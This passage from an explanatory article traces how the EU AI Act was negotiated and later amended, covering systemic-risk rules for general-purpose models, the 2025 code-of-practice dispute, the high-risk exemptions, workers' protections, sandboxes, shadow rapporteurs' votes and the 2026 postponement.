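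Exceeding the training compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the stricter tier because of its capabilities or reach. Training compute is easy to measure but an indirect guide to harm. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI*, identified the link between systemic risk and highly capable models as one of the deal's difficulties, and called for more clarity about what makes a risk systemic.

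In a March 2024 press release, Renew described its role in securing safeguards for foundation models as crucial. Hahn did not include these safeguards in her own list of successes in the same release, and she said she had wanted a more innovation-friendly law.

### The 2025 protest over the code of practice

The uncertainty about systemic risk soon caused a dispute. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted under the Commission's AI Office. The March 2025 draft listed risks that providers of the most powerful models had to assess and others, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy, that they could choose to consider.

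That month Benifei and six of the shadows (Voss, Clune, Vitanov, Hahn, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky) wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for Spain, also signed. They said that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" and urged Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

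The signatories argued that the drafters had confused which models the stricter rules cover with which risks their providers must assess. A model is covered because of its capability or reach, but its provider must then assess every kind of systemic risk, which the Act defines to include negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. They also cited rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that only the legislature can set the essential rules of a law, and argued that a code of practice therefore could not narrow them.

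The first part of the argument is strong, but the signatories left out part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which says the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A less capable model can also produce discriminatory text, so the drafters had some basis for treating discrimination differently from, say, help with building a biological weapon. However, a recital lists discrimination and threats to democratic processes among the possible systemic risks. The signatories had negotiated the text and could say what they had meant by it, but their recollection does not bind a court.

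They also signed as representatives of "the co-legislators", although no negotiator from the ECR, ID or The Left was among them. Złotowski and Rooken had signed the 2023 appeal but did not sign this protest. Tudorache did not sign it either. Their reasons are unknown, and the lack of their signatures does not show that they agreed with the draft.

The final code, published in July 2025, met the signatories about halfway. It ended the optional list. Providers that sign the code must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole when they look for systemic risks. But they must always carry out a full assessment for only four:

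- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

A provider needs to fully assess a risk to fundamental rights outside those four only if its own analysis finds the risk to be systemic. Part of that test is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have two more years to bring models already on the market by then into compliance. The 2026 amendment of the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them, so it can challenge a company that looks for risks to fundamental rights and concludes that none is systemic.

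## High-risk systems, workers' protection and the cost to companies

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems, so the law's cost and the protection it gives both depend on which systems are classed as high-risk. In 2021 the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance, a total of roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. A start-up with one customer cannot spread this cost the way a company selling the same product to hundreds of customers can.

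Few MEPs disputed that software for hiring or dismissing people can do serious harm. Even Henna Virkkunen, the EPP member who later, as a Commission vice-president, proposed postponing these rules, said in June 2023 that closer auditing was justified when AI decides who gets a job, a place in education or a bank loan. The negotiators disagreed about whether every such system should face the full requirements and how much help companies should get.

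### From an automatic list to a test of risk

The Commission's text classified every AI system listed in an annex as high-risk. The list included AI for recruitment, such as software for screening or filtering applications. Before selling software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, a company would have had to check its training data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure a person could oversee the software. A company whose AI only removed duplicate applications might have faced the same duties.

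In June 2023 Parliament added the condition that a listed system would be high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The assessment would consider how severe, intense, probable and lasting the harm would be and whom it could affect. A company that thought its product did not pose such a risk would have to send its reasons to the national authority, which would have three months to object. The company could start selling in the meantime, but would face a fine if it had classified the product wrongly.

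The company with the ranking software would have had a weak case, because a low rank can keep someone from getting a job. But it could have tried, perhaps by arguing that recruiters read every CV anyway. HowTheyVote.eu lists two plenary votes on this paragraph, one on a rival amendment and one on part of the committees' wording. Table.Media reported that Parliament made no further changes to the text, so the committees' version survived both votes.

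The Council had its own way out for listed systems, which covered those whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The final Article 6, in the text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted in March 2024, combines the two ideas. Listed systems are high-risk by default, but a system escapes if it poses no significant risk and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications
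- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects departures from earlier decision-making patterns, without replacing a person's assessment
- prepares material for an assessment, for example by translating documents

This exemption does not cover systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example their performance at work. Software that ranks applicants does this almost by definition, so it is always high-risk.

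The exemption is narrower than Parliament's, but the checks on it are weaker. A company that relies on it must record its reasoning and register the product in an EU database, but authorities do not get the three months to object that Parliament wanted. Companies have an obvious interest in deciding that their own products are harmless, and regulators can overrule them later only if they notice the problem.

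### Konečná's conditions

Konečná wanted no exemption for AI used to decide on access to education, assess job applicants or dismiss someone. In the June 2023 debate, recorded by the European Parliament, she said these uses were always high-risk and complained that the committees' text no longer treated them as such automatically. She was right about the text, which applied the significant-risk test to the whole list.

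Her other main demand was a ban on using AI to monitor workers without their consent, a practice she called a corporate dystopia. The Commission had listed AI for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk, which left it legal. Under EU data protection law, an employee's consent is often invalid because people who depend on an employer for their income cannot easily refuse. It is therefore uncertain whether her rule would have worked as a near-total ban or only added a consent form that everyone signed when starting a job.

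Parliament did not adopt the amendments that she and Ernst had tabled on these points, on which her support for the bill depended.

The final Act met her first demand better than the text she had criticised. The profiling rule covers most software that evaluates applicants, pupils or staff, so a company can no longer argue that such a system poses too little risk to count as high-risk. She did not get the ban on monitoring. Parliament's position would also have required employers to consult workers' representatives and seek an agreement with them before introducing high-risk AI. Under the final law, employers only have to inform the representatives and the workers affected, although member states can set stricter rules.

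Voss was more relaxed about AI in the workplace. In *Axel Voss*, a To Vima interview after the final vote, he said he expected more use of algorithms in personnel decisions and thought the AI Act and the EU's law on platform work might already provide effective safeguards.

### What Voss wanted for companies

Voss first tried to limit what the law counted as AI. The Commission's definition covered statistical methods, search and optimisation as well as machine learning. At the joint committee meeting of 30 June 2022, he asked to exclude certain "static algorithms", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Vitanov wanted the definition to cover "the widest possible area". Rooken was closer to Vitanov, and his amendment to the definition, reproduced by Parltrack, explicitly included planning, search and optimisation.

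The definition of AI also mattered for hiring software. A program that ranks applicants by a fixed formula, with points for each year of experience, could have counted as AI under the Commission's text. The final Act does not count it as AI because it excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Voss therefore got much of what he wanted, though a fixed formula can also discriminate, for instance by penalising people who took time off to raise children. According to Tudorache, every group supported Parliament's 2023 definition, which Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* described as entirely different from the earlier approach.

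His opinion for the legal affairs committee kept the basic definition but proposed exemptions. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), dated 12 September, would have exempted research and testing before a product reached the market, and open-source AI until someone put it into service or charged for it. Companies already required to run a risk management system under another EU law could have used that system for the AI Act as well.

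The boldest proposal would have exempted AI used only between businesses from the high-risk rules, as long as it posed no risk to health, safety, the environment or fundamental rights. That condition resembles the test Parliament adopted nine months later, though it is unclear whether one led to the other. The ranking software would probably not have qualified because, although one business sells it to another, it can harm applicants.

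The opinion was less one-sided than Voss's reputation might suggest. It included a right to an explanation for people affected by AI decisions, and it deleted the Act's exclusion of military AI. Because it was a committee's text, it is a better guide to what Voss could get adopted than to what he wanted. Karen Melchior, a Renew member of the same committee, said in the June debate that the right to an explanation and the room for open-source developers had both made it into Parliament's text.

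In that debate Voss compared the bill with the Commission's 2020 white paper, which had promised an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", and he thought only the trust was left. He also warned against repeating the mistakes of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and wanted the same rules to apply in practice across the EU.

By March 2024 it was too late to change the bill, and many EPP members disliked the deal. Voss drew up a ten-point plan to make it easier for them to approve it, according to Table.Media's *EPP assigns Commission homework for AI regulation* (2024). Voss (2024), in *Ten steps to make the AI Act an EU success story*, asked the Commission to do the following, among other things:

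- speed up technical standards, which companies could follow to show that they complied
- publish guidelines on the high-risk exemption at least six months before the rules applied
- identify contradictions and overlaps with other EU laws, and make clear which regulator leads
- build a free-standing compliance tool for small firms, with a legal presumption that a firm that passed it complied with the Act
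- suspend fines, and encourage member states to do so, until it had carried out the rest of the plan

The last two points go well beyond clarifying the law. A presumption of compliance would shift the burden of proof from the company to the regulator, which would have to show that a product was faulty despite its passing result. A strict reading would also have delayed fines until all nine other points were complete, including a larger digital budget and better salaries for AI experts.

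His case on timing was stronger. A small firm cannot use a standard to keep its compliance costs down until that standard exists. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing the guidelines on the exemption.

### Sandboxes and the rights assessment

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The company gets advice and some protection from fines if it follows the agreed plan, but it remains liable for harm to others. Sandboxes were the least divisive form of help for companies. Clune and Hahn both promoted them in the June debate, and Złotowski's ECR colleague Adam Bielan said their group had pushed for one in every member state. The Commission had let governments decide whether to create any. Parliament required at least one per country, and the final Act kept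 this requirement.

Voss thought sandboxes would supply the data needed to train AI systems, while Clune hoped they would steer development towards the most valuable areas. In 2024 Voss wanted sandboxes for particular industries, because he feared that 27 similar national ones would compete with each other. Renew Europe (2024) listed sandboxes among the measures it had secured for innovation and small firms, though the political groups agreed on them so widely that no single group can claim much of the credit.

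Złotowski, whose main concern was the new paperwork for small firms, was content with the result. He thanked the rapporteurs for a delicate compromise and wanted the rules in place as soon as possible.

The fundamental rights impact assessment came mainly from the left and would have added to the paperwork. Its supporters wanted whoever uses a high-risk system to work out beforehand whom it might harm. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, cannot know whether an employer will use it for ten vacancies or ten thousand, or whether anyone will check the rejections. Vitanov's group called for the assessment in June 2022, and Benifei described it as a crucial point missing from the Commission's proposal.

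After a year and a half of negotiations, Van Sparrentak said the results she was proud of included the assessment and the right to information and an explanation. She did not want computers to decide who would turn out to be a fraudster based on their neighbourhood, sports club or parents' jobs. Lagodinsky put more emphasis on the law's limits, saying that most uses of AI would fall outside it and that this was good.

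Rooken again sided with the left. He proposed an assessment that covered the system's purpose, where and how long it would run, its legality, the groups at risk of discrimination and the steps to reduce any harm. He also wanted users to publish the assessment. Another of his amendments would have given people the right not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by a high-risk system. In a statement carried by EUbusiness (2023), digital rights campaigners called Parliament's version of the assessment a positive step.

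Parliament's version of the assessment duty applied to companies as well as public authorities. The final Act limits it mostly to public bodies and private providers of public services, plus companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that ranks job applicants with AI must carry out an assessment, but a supermarket using the same software does not have to. This was probably the largest loss for the Greens and S&D in this part of the law, because private employers do most of the hiring.

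### Identity and Democracy

Lacapelle left almost nothing on record about high-risk systems, workers or costs. Other ID members spoke for the group in June 2023, and they did not have a common position.

Vistisen wanted the law to rank free speech and other fundamental rights above its business rules. Philippe Olivier, from Lacapelle's own party, accepted that regulation was necessary but thought it would not be enough. He said the EU had missed every technological turn in thirty years, and that it exported talent and raw materials while importing digital products. His complaint was close to Voss's, but he offered no proposal for high-risk systems. Alessandro Panza warned that a "bulimia" of rules would burden small firms.

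ID split by nationality in the committee vote. Its French members, including Lacapelle, voted for the report, while the Italians, a German and Vistisen, who is Danish, abstained.

### How the shadows voted

The committee roll call of 11 May 2023, published by the European Parliament, lists nine of the twelve shadow rapporteurs. The March 2024 figures below are group totals from HowTheyVote.eu, so they do not show how any individual shadow rapporteur voted.

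| Shadow | Committee vote, May 2023 | Group's final vote, March 2024 (for / against / abstained) | View of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clune | For | EPP: 153 / 1 / 4 | Would build public trust and certainty |
| Voss | Not listed | EPP: 153 / 1 / 4 | A step forward, but vague and over-complicated |
| Vitanov | For | S&D: 129 / 0 / 1 | A thin balance between rights and innovation |
| Hahn | For | Renew: 80 / 2 / 7 | Important successes, but not innovation-friendly enough |
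| Van Sparrentak | For | Greens/EFA: 58 / 6 / 0 | Proud of the rights assessment and right to an explanation |
| Lagodinsky | Not listed | Greens/EFA: 58 / 6 / 0 | Weaker than he wanted, but better than no law |
| Złotowski | For | ECR: 38 / 8 / 13 | A delicate compromise, needed quickly |
| Rooken | For | ECR: 38 / 8 / 13 | Usually opposes EU laws, but this one protects rights |
| Lacapelle | For | ID: 41 / 1 / 11 | Welcomed the exceptions for police |
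| Madison | Not listed | ID: 41 / 1 / 11 | None found |
| Konečná | Against | The Left: 4 / 21 / 4 | Too weak on workers, education and biometric tracking |
| Ernst | Against | The Left: 4 / 21 / 4 | Too many exceptions, and no bans on AI in migration |

Voss, Clune and Vitanov very likely voted for the final Act if they took part, since their groups were almost unanimous. Hahn's vote is harder to infer because nine Renew members did not support the text and 19 of the 85 Germans who voted abstained, a larger share than among French, Italian, Spanish or Polish members.

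Individual votes in the June 2023 plenary are no easier to infer, though Rooken had announced his support. Konečná's conditions had not been met by the final vote, so if she kept her word, she voted against or abstained. Most of the other shadows who spoke praised the text without saying how they would vote.

### The 2026 postponement

The EU reopened the high-risk rules before they began to apply. According to the European Commission, the original start date was 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would have made the start depend on when standards and guidance were available. The final version, in force since July 2026, instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

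According to Stieffatre's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*, Voss, Hahn and van Sparrentak were shadow rapporteurs again. Benifei, a rapporteur on the original Act, was now also a shadow. The new rapporteurs were Michael McNamara, from Renew, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who had been one of only two in her group to vote against the committee report in May 2023.

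The EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* quotes Voss's aim as "fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies". The group wanted existing industry rules to apply where a product would otherwise fall under several sets of rules. In June 2023 Andreas Schwab had told Parliament that it had already avoided double regulation of medical technology. His group evidently no longer thought the Act had solved the problem. The postponement went further than the suspension of fines in Voss's ten-point plan, because it delayed the duties themselves.

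It is less clear what Hahn and van Sparrentak asked for. The two rapporteurs' draft contained only what they could agree on, and several shadows then tabled amendments, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*. Hahn and van Sparrentak both signed the March 2025 letter about the code of practice, but that does not show where they stood on a delay, because this time the legislature itself was changing the law.

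On 18 March 2026 the committees approved the report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The report also included a ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. Voss presumably voted in favour, since he promoted the text that day. The totals do not show how Hahn or van Sparrentak voted. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments eight days later and sent the file back to the committees for talks with the Council.
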